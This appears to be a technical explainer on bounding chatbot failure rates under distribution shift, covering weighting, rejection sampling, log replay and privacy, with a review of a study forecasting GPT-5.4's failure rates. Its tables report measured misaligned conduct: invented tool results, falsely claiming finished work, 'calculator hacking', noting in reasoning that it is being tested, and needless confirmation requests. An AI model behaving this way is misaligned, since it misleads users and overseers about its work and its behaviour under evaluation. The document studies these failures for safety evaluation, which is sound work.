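The simplest bound uses only the largest weight, which is ten. No kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, so the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. For 16 failures in 10,000 prompts, the exact upper bound on the test rate is 0.24 percent, so the upper bound on the rate in use is 2.4 percent. This bound is valid however the failures are spread across groups, but it treats every failure as if it had happened in an emotional conversation, the kind of input with the largest weight.

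Park and colleagues used this method as a baseline in an image-labelling task with 345 possible labels and a 10 percent error target. After calibration on six styles of image, it returned an average of 142 labels for each sketch and missed the correct label only 2 percent of the time. For clip art and infographics, it returned all 345 labels, which always include the correct one but give the user no information.

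Their own proposal is *rejection sampling*, in which the developer keeps each test case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. This keeps all 100 emotional conversations, about 300 of the 900 prompts in less-tested languages and about 600 of the 9,000 routine chats. The roughly 1,000 remaining cases are a random sample from the real mix, so the exact binomial bound applies to them. The developer should expect about four failures, which would give an upper bound of 0.9 percent.

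Even with the same data, the bound varies with how many of the 16 failures the random draw keeps. In about 95 percent of draws, between two and six failures remain and the bound is between 0.6 and 1.2 percent. The guarantee covers a single draw, so it would no longer hold if a developer repeated the procedure and published the lowest bound. A reader could not tell from the published number that this had happened.

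A third approach keeps every case. The average of weight times loss equals the failure rate in use, so any bound on the mean of a bounded quantity can be applied to these products, which here lie between 0 and 10. Pournaderi describes a method of this type by Almeida and colleagues, *importance-weighted learn-then-test*. It tests candidate thresholds one at a time, beginning with the most cautious, and stops at the first that it cannot certify. For a single fixed system, one version reduces to the upper bound

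R̂ + s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where R̂ is the weighted estimate, s is the standard deviation of the weighted losses and W is the largest weight. For the developer's 16 failures, the three terms are 0.43, 0.44 and 0.86 percentage points, for a total of 1.7 percent. Half of the bound comes from the last term, which would be the same if the test had found no failures. A different inequality, Hoeffding–Bentkus, gives 1.15 percent.

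Pournaderi's own method, the *inflated weighted quantile*, uses the weighted conformal threshold but aims for an error rate below the target by a safety margin. For a small target α, the margin is roughly

√(2 ln(1/δ) × α × T / n)

where T is the average weight over the part of real use, of total share α, that has the largest weights. For a fixed system, the developer can certify a failure rate of α if the weighted estimate is below α by at least the margin. At α = 1.3 percent the margin is about 0.9 points, just small enough to certify the developer's estimate of 0.43 percent.

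| Method | Cases | Failures | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 10,000 | 16 | 2.4% |
| Learn-then-test, first version | 10,000 | 16 | 1.7% |
| Inflated weighted quantile | 10,000 | 16 | 1.3% |
| Learn-then-test, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 10,000 | 16 | 1.15% |
| Rejection sampling | about 1,000 | 4 | 0.9% |
| Fresh random sample of real use | 10,000 | 41 | 0.53% |

The true rate is 0.41 percent, so every bound in the table is correct. The best bound from the skewed sample is no better than one from 1,000 graded conversations drawn at random from real use. The method that discards nine-tenths of the data gives the lowest bound here because it can use the exact binomial calculation, while the methods that keep all the data rely on looser inequalities.

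### When the largest weights are rare

The inflated weighted quantile does better when the largest weights apply to only a small part of real use. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05 percent of the calibration data but about 1 percent of the target population. Its members have a weight of about 21 and everyone else has 0.99, with an error target of 5 percent.

Rejection sampling keeps only about 5 percent of the calibration cases, because it keeps each case with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, 21. The subgroup makes up less than the 5 percent of the population in which errors are allowed, so averaging the weights over the most heavily weighted 5 percent gives T = 5.2, a quarter of the largest weight. On simulated data, Pournaderi measured how much wider each method's prediction intervals were than those of weighted conformal prediction with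 no safety margin. All figures are for 95 percent confidence.

| Method | Extra width, 2,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 99% | 88% | 82% |
| Learn-then-test, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 57% | 27% | 11% |
| Rejection sampling | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| Inflated weighted quantile | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| No weights, stricter target | 12% | 9% | 7% |

The method in the last row ignores the shift, except that it lowers the error target from 5 to about 4 percent to allow for the total variation distance between the two populations. With 2,000 or 5,000 cases, this crude method gives the narrowest intervals in the table. With 20,000, it no longer does, because the allowance does not shrink as the number of cases grows.

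Pournaderi also repeated rejection sampling 300 times on one fixed set of 5,000 calibration cases, and coverage varied by chance between 93.3 and 98.8 percent. The inflated weighted quantile gives the same result every time, but it requires more knowledge of the weights, including T. The widths in the table hold only if the developer knows these quantities exactly.

They can be estimated from ungraded inputs of the same kind as the calibration data, but a rare subgroup means many inputs are needed. Pournaderi uses half of the inputs to choose settings and half to certify the result, so with 10,000 inputs the certifying half contains 2.5 members of the subgroup on average. With 5,000 calibration cases, the extra width is then 29 percent, compared with 19 percent for rejection sampling. The two methods have about the same extra width when there are about 100,000 ungraded inputs.

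By Pournaderi's approximation, the weighted quantile needs a smaller margin than rejection sampling at 95 percent confidence if T is less than about 45 percent of the largest weight. The developer's T is well above this threshold. Emotional conversations are 10 percent of use and the tolerated failure rate is around 1 percent, so T is 10, the same as the largest weight. For rare failures, even a small group's share of use can exceed the tolerated failure rate.

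Clipping fails for the same reason, but Pournaderi's certificates permit it if the developer adds an allowance for the weight removed. In the subgroup example, the allowance for clipping away all the extra weight uses 1 percentage point of a 5-point target, which can be acceptable. Clipping the developer's weights at 5 would require an allowance of about 5 points, several times the failure rate the developer hopes to certify.

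### What estimated weights do to the guarantee

The guarantee so far assumes correct weights, but in practice the developer estimates them. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that errors in the weights reduce average coverage by at most half of the weights' average absolute error over the calibration distribution.

Suppose again that the developer believes emotional conversations make up 5 percent of use when they actually make up 10, and that routine chats make up 65 percent when they actually make up 60. The weights are then 5 instead of 10 for emotional conversations and 0.72 instead of 0.67 for routine chats. Half the average absolute error in the weights is 0.05, so a filter designed to catch 95 percent of cases might catch only 90 percent. The same 5-point allowance would make a bound on a failure rate of 0.41 percent useless.

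The actual error is much smaller. The developer has assigned 5 percent of use to the wrong group, and the two groups' failure rates differ by 1.9 percentage points, so the estimate is off by only 0.095 points. Pournaderi shows more generally that, for the sample in hand, only the part of the weight error that is related to the scores reduces coverage. In simulations with weights from a well-chosen logistic regression, that part was 4 to 28 times smaller than the total variation distance between the estimated and true populations. A developer who doesn't know the true weights can't measure that part.

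Park and colleagues instead build uncertainty about the weights into the bound. They compute an interval for each weight, then use the top of the interval for cases where the system failed and the bottom for cases where it did not. No other choice of weights within the intervals gives a higher bound.

If the developer knew each weight only to within 20 percent either way, rejection sampling would still keep about four failures, but among only about 670 cases. The upper bound would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. The confidence level of the combined guarantee would also fall, to 90 percent if the intervals for the weights and the binomial bound each hold with 95 percent confidence.

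Park and colleagues calibrated on ordinary photographs and tested on distorted ones. Rejection sampling with single estimated weights returned all 1,000 possible labels. With intervals, it returned 36 on average and stayed within the error target. The intervals assume that the two distributions are smooth, to a degree the researchers set in advance.

A second paper, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), finds that coverage can vary less when the weights are estimated partly from the calibration inputs than when the true weights are used. Developers who estimate this variability by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling their own data) therefore have to recompute the weights for each resample, because holding them fixed gives the wrong answer. These results describe large samples, and the developer's sample is effectively small because it contains only two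 failures in the most important group.

### Applications to language models

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of bound to a chatbot. Their method chooses among candidate system prompts, keeping only those whose risk it can bound below a limit. For one system prompt, they asked whether results on fairly ordinary queries could bound the toxicity of responses to deliberately harmful ones.

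They had 40,000 scored examples from a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and 38,961 unscored queries from people hired to attack a model. They used about a tenth of the data to train a classifier on text embeddings. They then turned its output into weight intervals, as Park and colleagues do, and applied rejection sampling with a further correction for uncertainty in the weights. The results are median toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

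| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Upper bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Upper bound that allows for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on the harmful queries | 0.00083 |

The unadjusted bound was too low by about 6 percent, and the adjusted bound was nearly 19 times the measured value. The adjusted bound is still useful to someone who only needs to know that the median is below 0.025, the example Zollo and colleagues give. But half of all responses could be much worse without changing the median. A bound on the rare, very toxic responses would depend on far fewer examples and would probably be even looser.

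Other methods select which individual outputs to trust. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) consider a hospital that uses a language model's radiology reports only when they are likely to match an expert's. They distinguish the expected loss per case received from the average loss per report used. If the hospital receives 1,000 cases, uses 100 reports and finds 5 of them badly wrong, the first figure is 0.5 percent and the second is 5 percent. The second figure matters to a patient whose doctor relies on one of those reports. Bai and Jin extend their method to covariate shift, but both guarantees are averages over possible calibration samples.

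*Certify or Refuse* (2026) adapts an existing approach to the available sample. It divides the permitted probability of a false certificate among errors in the estimated weights, the risk tests for all the candidate thresholds, and tests of whether the system still answers often enough. The more thresholds the developer tries, the stricter each test has to be.

### A certificate for the wrong failure rate

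Every method in this section assumes covariate shift. The weight intervals still need this assumption because they allow for uncertainty about the mix of inputs but not about the failure rates.

In the earlier example where the model fails three times as often in real emotional conversations as in scripted ones, the true overall rate is 0.81 percent. The rejection-sampling bound of 0.9 percent is above the true rate only because the bound is loose. If the developer tests 100,000 prompts in the same proportions, rejection sampling will keep about 10,000 cases with about 41 failures. The developer will then have a formal certificate that the failure rate is at most 0.53 percent, which is below the true rate.

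The developer can add an allowance by assuming that no group fails more than, say, three times as often in use as in the test. Multiplying the bound by three gives 1.6 percent, which is correct here, but the developer has to choose the factor of three using information from outside the test.

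## Turning logged conversations into an evaluation sample

A developer who already has users can replace the scripted test conversations with real ones from the log. That removes the main reason for the threefold allowance, but a log is also a sample, and it needs corrections of its own. The developer works through these steps in order:

1. Choose the dates that the sample will cover.
2. Draw turns or users at random from the log.
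3. Undo any uneven sampling in the log itself.
4. Weight the usable turns to match counts of all traffic.
5. Adjust the weights for any planned launch to new users.
6. Cut each conversation off after the chosen user message, have the new model write the next reply, and grade it.
7. Compute the weighted failure rate, with an interval that allows for several turns from the same person.

### The time window

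Sampling conversations from a long period captures seasonal changes such as exams and holidays, but a short, recent period is closer to the traffic the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues used a long period and later suspected that recent weeks would have been better. The rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also updated system prompts while each model was in use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) likewise suggests using the most recent data available.

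Traffic to a fixed model can change quickly. Kireyev found that, in a pool of risky prompts, one version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4 percent of those from November 2023 and 25.4 percent of those from March 2024. Once the analysis accounted for each prompt's content, the date barely helped predict refusals, which suggests that the refusal rate rose because of a change in the prompts rather than in the model.

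Suppose that emotional conversations' share of use is growing by half a percentage point each month and will average 10 percent over the three months after release, when the true failure rate will be 0.41 percent. In a sample from the last month before release, they would make up 9 percent of conversations, and the developer would measure a failure rate of 0.39 percent. In a sample from the last twelve months before release, they would make up 6.25 percent, and the measured rate would be 0.34 percent.

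The shorter window does not necessarily make the estimate less precise. If the developer can grade 10,000 turns, one month of a popular product supplies far more than that. However, some kinds of conversation do not occur in that month. A developer releasing a model in September could add turns from the previous September, or keep a full year of turns and weight them to match the latest month's mix. Weighting corrects the share of each kind of conversation, but the older turns still reflect how people wrote at the time and contain replies from older models.

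### Drawing and weighting the turns

The sampling method should depend on whether the claim is about turns or users. To estimate a failure rate per turn, the developer draws uniformly from all eligible user messages, as Williams and colleagues do. To estimate an average over users, the developer draws users first and then one turn from each. A uniform draw of turns can also estimate the average over users if the developer weights each turn by one divided by the number of turns its user sent in the window.

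The developer can give some turns a higher chance of being drawn than others. For example, it could make turns that trigger a safety filter ten times as likely to be drawn, then give each of them a tenth of the weight. These weights are exact because the developer set the probabilities. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling for failures too rare to appear in a uniform draw.

Next, the developer corrects for any uneven sampling in the log, as OpenAI does with daily weights for its usage statistics. Suppose the log keeps 2 percent of turns on weekdays but 1 percent at weekends, and people send the same number of turns every day. If emotional conversations make up 8 percent of weekday turns and 15 percent of weekend turns, they make up 10 percent of all turns but 9.2 percent of logged turns. Counting each logged weekend turn twice restores the 10 percent.

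The usable turns are only part of the traffic, because some people have withheld their data. The developer can usually count all turns by country, language, plan and device without reading any of them. If 60 percent of the turns with a given combination of these traits are usable, each of those usable turns gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the developer has only a separate set of totals for each trait, it can rake the sample, which means adjusting the weights repeatedly until the weighted sample matches all the totals.

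These weights correct for opt-outs only to the extent that the counted traits explain them. Suppose half of all turns come from phones and half from computers, and that 16 percent of phone turns and 4 percent of computer turns belong to emotional conversations. Suppose also that the true failure rate is 0.41 percent. The table compares two reasons turns might be missing.

| Why turns are missing | Failure rate in the usable log | After weighting by device |
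|---|---|---|
| People share 50% of phone turns and 90% of computer turns, whatever the topic | 0.38% | 0.41% |
| People share 50% of emotional turns and 90% of others, on either device | 0.34% | 0.34% |

The weights remove the whole error in the first case but almost none in the second, where people on both devices withhold the same kind of conversation. To correct the second case, the developer would need a count of emotional conversations in all traffic, perhaps from an automatic classifier that reports only totals. With that count, the largest weight would be about 1.7, and 10,000 logged turns would be about as informative as 7,500 random ones. The 10,000 prompts in the developer's original test were about as informative as 1,600 random ones, so even a log with many opt-outs can be a much better starting point. The correction assumes that the system fails as often in the emotional conversations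 people share as in those they withhold.

The totals also have to be in the right unit. OpenAI classifies each user by the language in which they send the most messages, then reports each language's share of weekly users. Someone who writes 60 percent of their messages in Portuguese and 40 percent in English counts only as a Portuguese speaker. A developer who weighted turns to match those shares would overweight the languages of people who send few messages.

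### New users at launch

A log covers only people who already use the system. Suppose that the new model's release coincides with a launch in another country, which the developer expects to supply 20 percent of all turns. Judging by a similar country where the product is already available, 80 percent of the new country's turns will be in less-tested languages, 10 percent will be routine chats and 10 percent will be emotional conversations. The failure rate among the new users would be 0.61 percent, and the overall rate would rise from 0.41 to 0.45 percent. If the launch supplied 40 percent of turns instead, the overall rate would be 0.49 percent.

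The developer should publish the whole range, since these weights depend on a business forecast that could easily be wrong. Turns from long-standing users may also be poor substitutes for turns from newcomers, even in the same language, so it is probably better to give the extra weight to turns from users' first few weeks. Weighting cannot help if nobody in the log writes the new country's main language.

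### Why old replies cannot stand in for new ones

The log already contains the old model's replies, and the developer may have graded many of them. In principle, weights could make these replies represent the new model too. Let x be a conversation prefix and y the reply. The full weight is

[p(x)/q(x)] × [π(y | x)/μ(y | x)]

Here p and q are the shares of that prefix in future use and in the log, and π and μ are the probabilities of the reply under the new and old models. The first factor is the importance weight from earlier sections, and the second factor causes the problem.

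A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a reply is a product over its tokens, and so is the ratio between the two models. Suppose that at each token the old model chooses between two words with equal probability, while the new one favours one of them by 66 to 34. The mean squared ratio is then about 1.1 per token. Over 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, the mean squared weight is

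1.1²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁸

By Kish's measure, 200 million logged replies would be equivalent to about one fresh reply. Chatterjee and Diaconis's less strict threshold is about 26,000 logged replies in this example, but it rises to about 700 million if the replies are 400 tokens long.

Real differences between models can be much larger. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a language model's behaviour on its first and second turns at competition mathematics problems. The logarithm of the ratio averaged 0.13 per token but 142 over a whole reply, a weight of more than 10⁶¹. The paper concludes that weighting whole replies is infeasible.

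Researchers who train models on old replies face the same problem and have tried to shrink the weights. One method takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps long replies from getting enormous weights. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this introduces a length-dependent bias, because a short and a long reply with the same average ratio per token get equal weights although their true weights differ.

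Landesberg and Narayan tested the idea on model evaluation, using about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Estimates using standard normalised weights put pairs of models in the right order only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Scoring fresh replies with a calibrated automatic judge gave the right order 94 percent of the time. Weighting failed even for a clone of the logged model, where every weight should have been exactly 1. Recomputing the probabilities of the logged replies introduced so much error that the effective sample size was 26 percent of the actual sample size.

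Their results do not rule out weighting, which may work when replies are short, when the new model is nearly identical to the old one, or when the model only chooses among a few tools. As a rule of thumb, Landesberg and Narayan require at least 70 percent of the logged replies to fall in the region where the new model typically writes. For models that differed meaningfully from the logged one, the share was 19 to 49 percent.

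Deployment simulation avoids the difficulty by replacing the old reply with one generated by the new model. Because y then comes from π, the second factor disappears and only the prefix weight p(x)/q(x) remains. The developer has to generate and grade the new replies.

### Conversations that the old model shaped

Prefix weights still have some of the same problem, because a prefix with three user messages also contains two replies from the old model. How common that prefix will be after release depends partly on how likely the new model is to write those two replies, so the correct weight would include another product over all their tokens. The developer cannot usefully calculate that product, so weights based on language, plan or topic leave it out. Only prefixes consisting of a single opening message avoid this problem, since they contain no earlier replies.

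People would also have answered the new model differently. Suppose the old model tends to end emotional conversations early by recommending a helpline, while the new one keeps people talking. Emotional conversations might then grow from 10 to 15 percent of turns, and the overall failure rate would be 0.50 percent even if the rate within each group stayed the same. Replaying the old conversations would still give 0.41 percent.

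Replay can also hide errors that build on each other. If the new model tends to accept a user's false belief in its second reply and reinforce it in its tenth, a test of the tenth reply could miss this, because the first nine replies came from a different model that may have corrected the user. Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation for this reason. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but the models came from the same series, and a new model that behaves very differently could produce a larger error. A developer can check for this problem by reporting failure rates separately for opening messages and later turns, and by simulating full conversations in the groups where a change in users' behaviour would matter most.

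The approach comes from online advertising. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied the system that places advertisements beside Bing search results. Comparing two versions on live traffic typically took a couple of months, so they wanted to use existing records to work out how the system would have performed in the past if a different model had chosen the advertisements "without incurring user or advertiser reactions".

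That last condition is an *isolation assumption*, meaning that what happens on one page does not affect later ones. It is only partly true, because showing more advertisements can raise revenue today while teaching people to ignore them or use another search engine. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend stating the assumption openly and tracking other measures, such as how relevant human judges find the advertisements, to detect a loss of satisfaction before it reduces traffic. For a chatbot, equivalent measures might be the number of turns per conversation or how often people rephrase a request.

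The outcome in advertising is a click, which only a person can supply, so Bottou and colleagues had to reweight clicks that people had already made. But a grader can judge from the reply alone whether a chatbot has insulted someone. Replay therefore works for failures that are visible in the reply, but not for anything that depends on what the user does next.

### Users' reactions to refusals

Kireyev measured one such reaction without running an experiment. Because chatbots choose words partly at random, the same model may refuse a request one time and answer it another. In one pool of conversations, ten people or sessions submitted the same request for a cartoon synopsis, and the model refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal with how often they did so after an answer to a very similar prompt.

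This comparison produced the earlier figures for GPT-4o, a drop of 7.6 percentage points in general WildChat traffic and 2.9 points in the pool enriched for risky requests. The model's refusals therefore affect which later turns are available for replay, and the size of the effect may depend on who is using the model. A new model that refused less often would have longer conversations on risky subjects, and the old log would contain too few of these longer conversations.

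The evidence that the two populations differ is weaker than it appears from the two estimates alone. Their 95 percent intervals overlap (2.7 to 12.6 points and 1.5 to 4.4 points). If the pools are independent, the difference of 4.7 points has an interval of about −0.5 to 9.9, which includes zero. The pool labels are also slightly misleading, because Kireyev analysed only prompts above a low risk score in both pools. Those prompts made up 39 percent of the general pool, and their median score was higher there (0.18) than in the enriched pool (0.14). The method also relies on the recorded prompt and its risk score capturing everything that affects both refusal and the user's next step.

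### Several turns from one person

Turns from one person resemble each other. Someone who has found a phrasing that confuses the model may use it every day, so twenty of that person's turns are less informative than single turns from twenty people. If each user in the sample contributes m turns, and the outcomes of two turns from the same user have correlation ρ, the variance of the failure rate grows by a factor of

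1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. When the failure rate is 0.41 percent, even this small correlation means that if one turn fails, another turn from the same user has a 5.4 percent chance of failing, 13 times the average.

A sample of 10,000 turns from 500 such users therefore provides about as much information as 5,100 independent turns. If 41 turns fail, the standard error rises from 0.064 to 0.089 percentage points. The exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate is 0.53 percent when turns are treated as independent. Dividing both the failures and the turns by 1.95 gives a rough bound of 0.59 percent.

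In practice, the developer does not need to know ρ. For each user u, add up w(y − R̂) over that user's turns, where w is a turn's weight, y is 1 for a failure and R̂ is the weighted failure rate. Call the sum eᵤ. The standard error is then approximately

√(Σ eᵤ²) / Σ w

A bootstrap also works if it resamples users with all their turns rather than individual turns. Both methods need a reasonable number of users with failures. If one person accounts for half the failures, no formula will give a reliable interval.

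If the Kireyev study had treated conversations as independent, it would have found nine significant drops in re-engagement after refusals, and one significant rise, among 13 combinations of model and pool. It instead computed intervals by user where possible, and by groups of near-identical prompts elsewhere, and found that seven of the drops were still significant but the rise was not.

The interval for that apparent rise, which involved GPT-3.5 Turbo, widened from between 6.0 and 10.3 points to between −5.9 and 22.2 points. The standard error grew by a factor of 6.55, so the variance grew by a factor of about 43. The pool averaged only three conversations per user, and at that average the simple formula gives at most a threefold increase in variance. The rest must come from a few people who returned many times or whose conversations carried large weights. Many users in that pool kept retrying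 refused requests, so their conversations were far from independent.

The accuracy of confidence intervals that ignore which user each turn came from depends on how often each person appears in the sample. A uniform draw of 10,000 turns from tens of millions of users will seldom pick anyone twice, so these intervals will be nearly right. This is probably true of the error bars in Williams and colleagues, which treat turns as independent. Repeated users are a more serious problem for small products, public datasets and samples that include several turns from each conversation.

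Taking only one turn per person removes the correlation between turns from the same user, but estimating a rate per turn then requires weighting each sampled turn by the number of turns its user sent. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. In the earlier example with 50 heavy and 950 light users, 1,000 sampled turns weighted this way would give about the same precision as 95 equally weighted turns.

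### Consent and privacy

The developer can use only the turns that consent rules allow, and privacy rules limit what the developer can learn about them. Both can make it harder to weight the sample well, because the people who withhold their data are often the ones whose traits the developer most needs to record.

Removing identities can make it impossible to group turns by user. Williams and colleagues stripped account-linked identifiers from the conversations before using them. WildChat includes a scrambled version of each user's network address, which Kireyev used to group conversations, but LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier. A developer can avoid the problem by computing the weights first, giving each user a random number used only for this test, and then deleting the account details. Even then, an unusual weight could reveal that someone belongs to a tiny group, so the developer may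 have to round the weights.

Some traits are missing because the company does not collect them, as with gender at OpenAI. The developer then cannot weight by gender, but can estimate how much the omission might matter. Suppose an anonymous survey finds that women send 50 percent of turns, while they probably send 40 percent of the turns in the usable log. If the failure rates for women and men differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, leaving gender out changes the estimated overall failure rate by at most 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 points. The developer could reasonably leave gender out and report that bound.

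Minimum group sizes restrict the weights further. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, Chatterji and colleagues could take results from their secure "clean room" only for groups of at least 100 users. Under such a rule, a language with 80 users has to be merged with others and cannot have its own weight. Merging protects those 80 people from identification, but it also makes a high failure rate among them hard to see.

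Published totals may also contain deliberate errors. OpenAI uses a technique called *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the counts behind its usage statistics so that nobody can learn much about any single message. The noise does not shrink for small groups. If its typical size were 20 turns, it would hardly affect a count of 50,000, but it would change a count of 100 by about a fifth, and the resulting weight by about as much. OpenAI also rounds shares to three decimal places, so a group with a published share of 0.1 percent could have a share anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.15 percent.

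Larger weights require more noise, because the amount OpenAI needs is proportional to the most that one message can change the statistics as a whole. In the first release, a message could affect 21 sets of figures and count for at most 1.5 in each, so the maximum change was √(21 × 1.5²), or 6.87. If messages could have a weight of 10, like the emotional conversations in the developer's original test, the maximum would be 46, and the noise would have to be almost seven times as large.

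If privacy rules change during the sampling period, the developer should compute separate weights for the periods before and after the change, using each period's own traffic counts, and compare the two weighted failure rates. Suppose 80 percent of turns were usable in the spring but only 50 percent were after a new consent screen appeared in June. Pooling the two periods would overrepresent the spring, and the people who stayed in the log after June may differ from those who left. If the weighted failure rate jumps in the week of the change while the mix of all traffic stays the same, the weights probably don't account for some difference between the people who opted out and those who stayed.

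## How well replayed conversations have forecast real failure rates

Unlike most safety tests, replayed conversations produce a forecast that a developer can check. Once the new model is in use, the developer can grade a random sample of its real replies in the same way and compare the failure rate with the forecast. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with mixed results.

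### The design of the test

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers sampled about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations with each of the three older models and 700,000 with GPT-5.4, with the exclusions described earlier. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they replayed conversations people had with GPT-5.2 between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026. They then compared the results with GPT-5.4's real replies from 12 to 26 March 2026.

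GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content, such as harassment, hate or encouraging delusions. The other nine concern misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work. For these nine, the grader also read the tested model's private reasoning. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the real rates, but made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

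The researchers compared replay with two cheaper methods. One assumes that each failure will be as common with the new model as it was with the last one. The other uses OpenAI's challenging prompts, which cover nine of the content categories. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in real use, so the researchers had to convert the rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating the three older models' failure rates on the prompts to their rates in real use. They then used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's real rate from its rate on the prompts. Three models are very few for fitting a line, so this method might forecast better with data from more models.

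### Rises and falls

Before a release, a developer will first want to know which failures will become more common. The comparison between replay and the challenging prompts covers 27 cases, one for each of nine content categories at each of three model changes. The table counts a forecast of no change as wrong.

| Change in the real rate | Replay right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
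| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

For the large changes, the two methods disagreed five times, and replay was right every time. Three of the five cases concern extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no failures from any of the models and so could not show a change. Without extremism, replay would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a smaller lead than the headline figures suggest. Over all 20 categories, replay got 84 percent of the large changes right. Neither method did much better than chance on the small changes, but this matters less because errors there have small consequences.

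These comparisons are between two models' replays, so a bias that affects both largely cancels. Replay estimated GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000 turns, when the real rate was 56.0. If replay understates the new model's rate by a similar proportion, the comparison between the two models is still fair. As with self-selected samples, the comparison can be more reliable than the estimated rates themselves.

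### Forecasts of the rates themselves

Replay also forecasts a rate for each type of failure, which the developer can use without conversion. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
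| Remarking in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was most accurate for false statements about tools (first row), which became three times as common with GPT-5.4. It forecast the new rate to within 5 percent. It was least accurate for *calculator hacking* (last row), in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that this had almost disappeared, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Chance cannot explain the miss, because a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases in the roughly 200,000 replayed conversations,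 and the graders found about three.

Over all three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this comes from the large differences between categories, so any method that predicts far more invented facts than extremism will score well. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that rates don't change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

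The no-change forecast was off by more than a factor of two in seven categories, and replay was off by that much in five. All five of replay's large errors were underestimates, which are dangerous in a safety claim because they make the system look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better in the categories that mattered, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of those 11 categories and in only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and selecting those that did guarantees that the no-change forecast was wrong in all of them.

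Before the new model's real rate is known, a developer can see only where the forecast differs from the old model's real rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. In five of them, the real rate moved in the forecast direction. In the other three (harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking), the replay forecast a clear improvement, but the real rate rose. A developer who hopes to report an improvement should therefore replay the old model too and compare the two replays.

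### The registered tests and their corrections

The researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rule in advance. The rule measures how improbable each forecast makes the real result. If the forecast rate is p and the graders find K failures in N real replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. This is a sound rule, in that a forecaster can expect the best score only by giving the true rate, but it gives most weight to common failures. A forecast of half the real rate costs 70 times as much for invented facts, at 322 per 100,000, as for extremism, at 4.6.

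By this score, replay beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was slightly worse on average. The researchers tested the average difference by recalculating it for every possible way of swapping the two methods' scores within categories. About 66 percent of the results were at least as good for replay as the real one (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that replay is better overall.

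That result depends heavily on two categories. Leaving out invented facts would make the average favour replay, while leaving out false statements about tools would make it count much more strongly against replay. The result is best read as a failure to distinguish the methods, rather than as evidence that they are equally good.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, by their account before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts with the same categories, hypotheses and scoring rule. These are the main forecasts, and although they came after the release, nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

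After seeing the outcome, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. An error in their code had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. The June version of their paper gives the number of categories in which replay scored better at each stage.

| Stage | Replay against no change | Replay against challenging prompts |
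|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Amended forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

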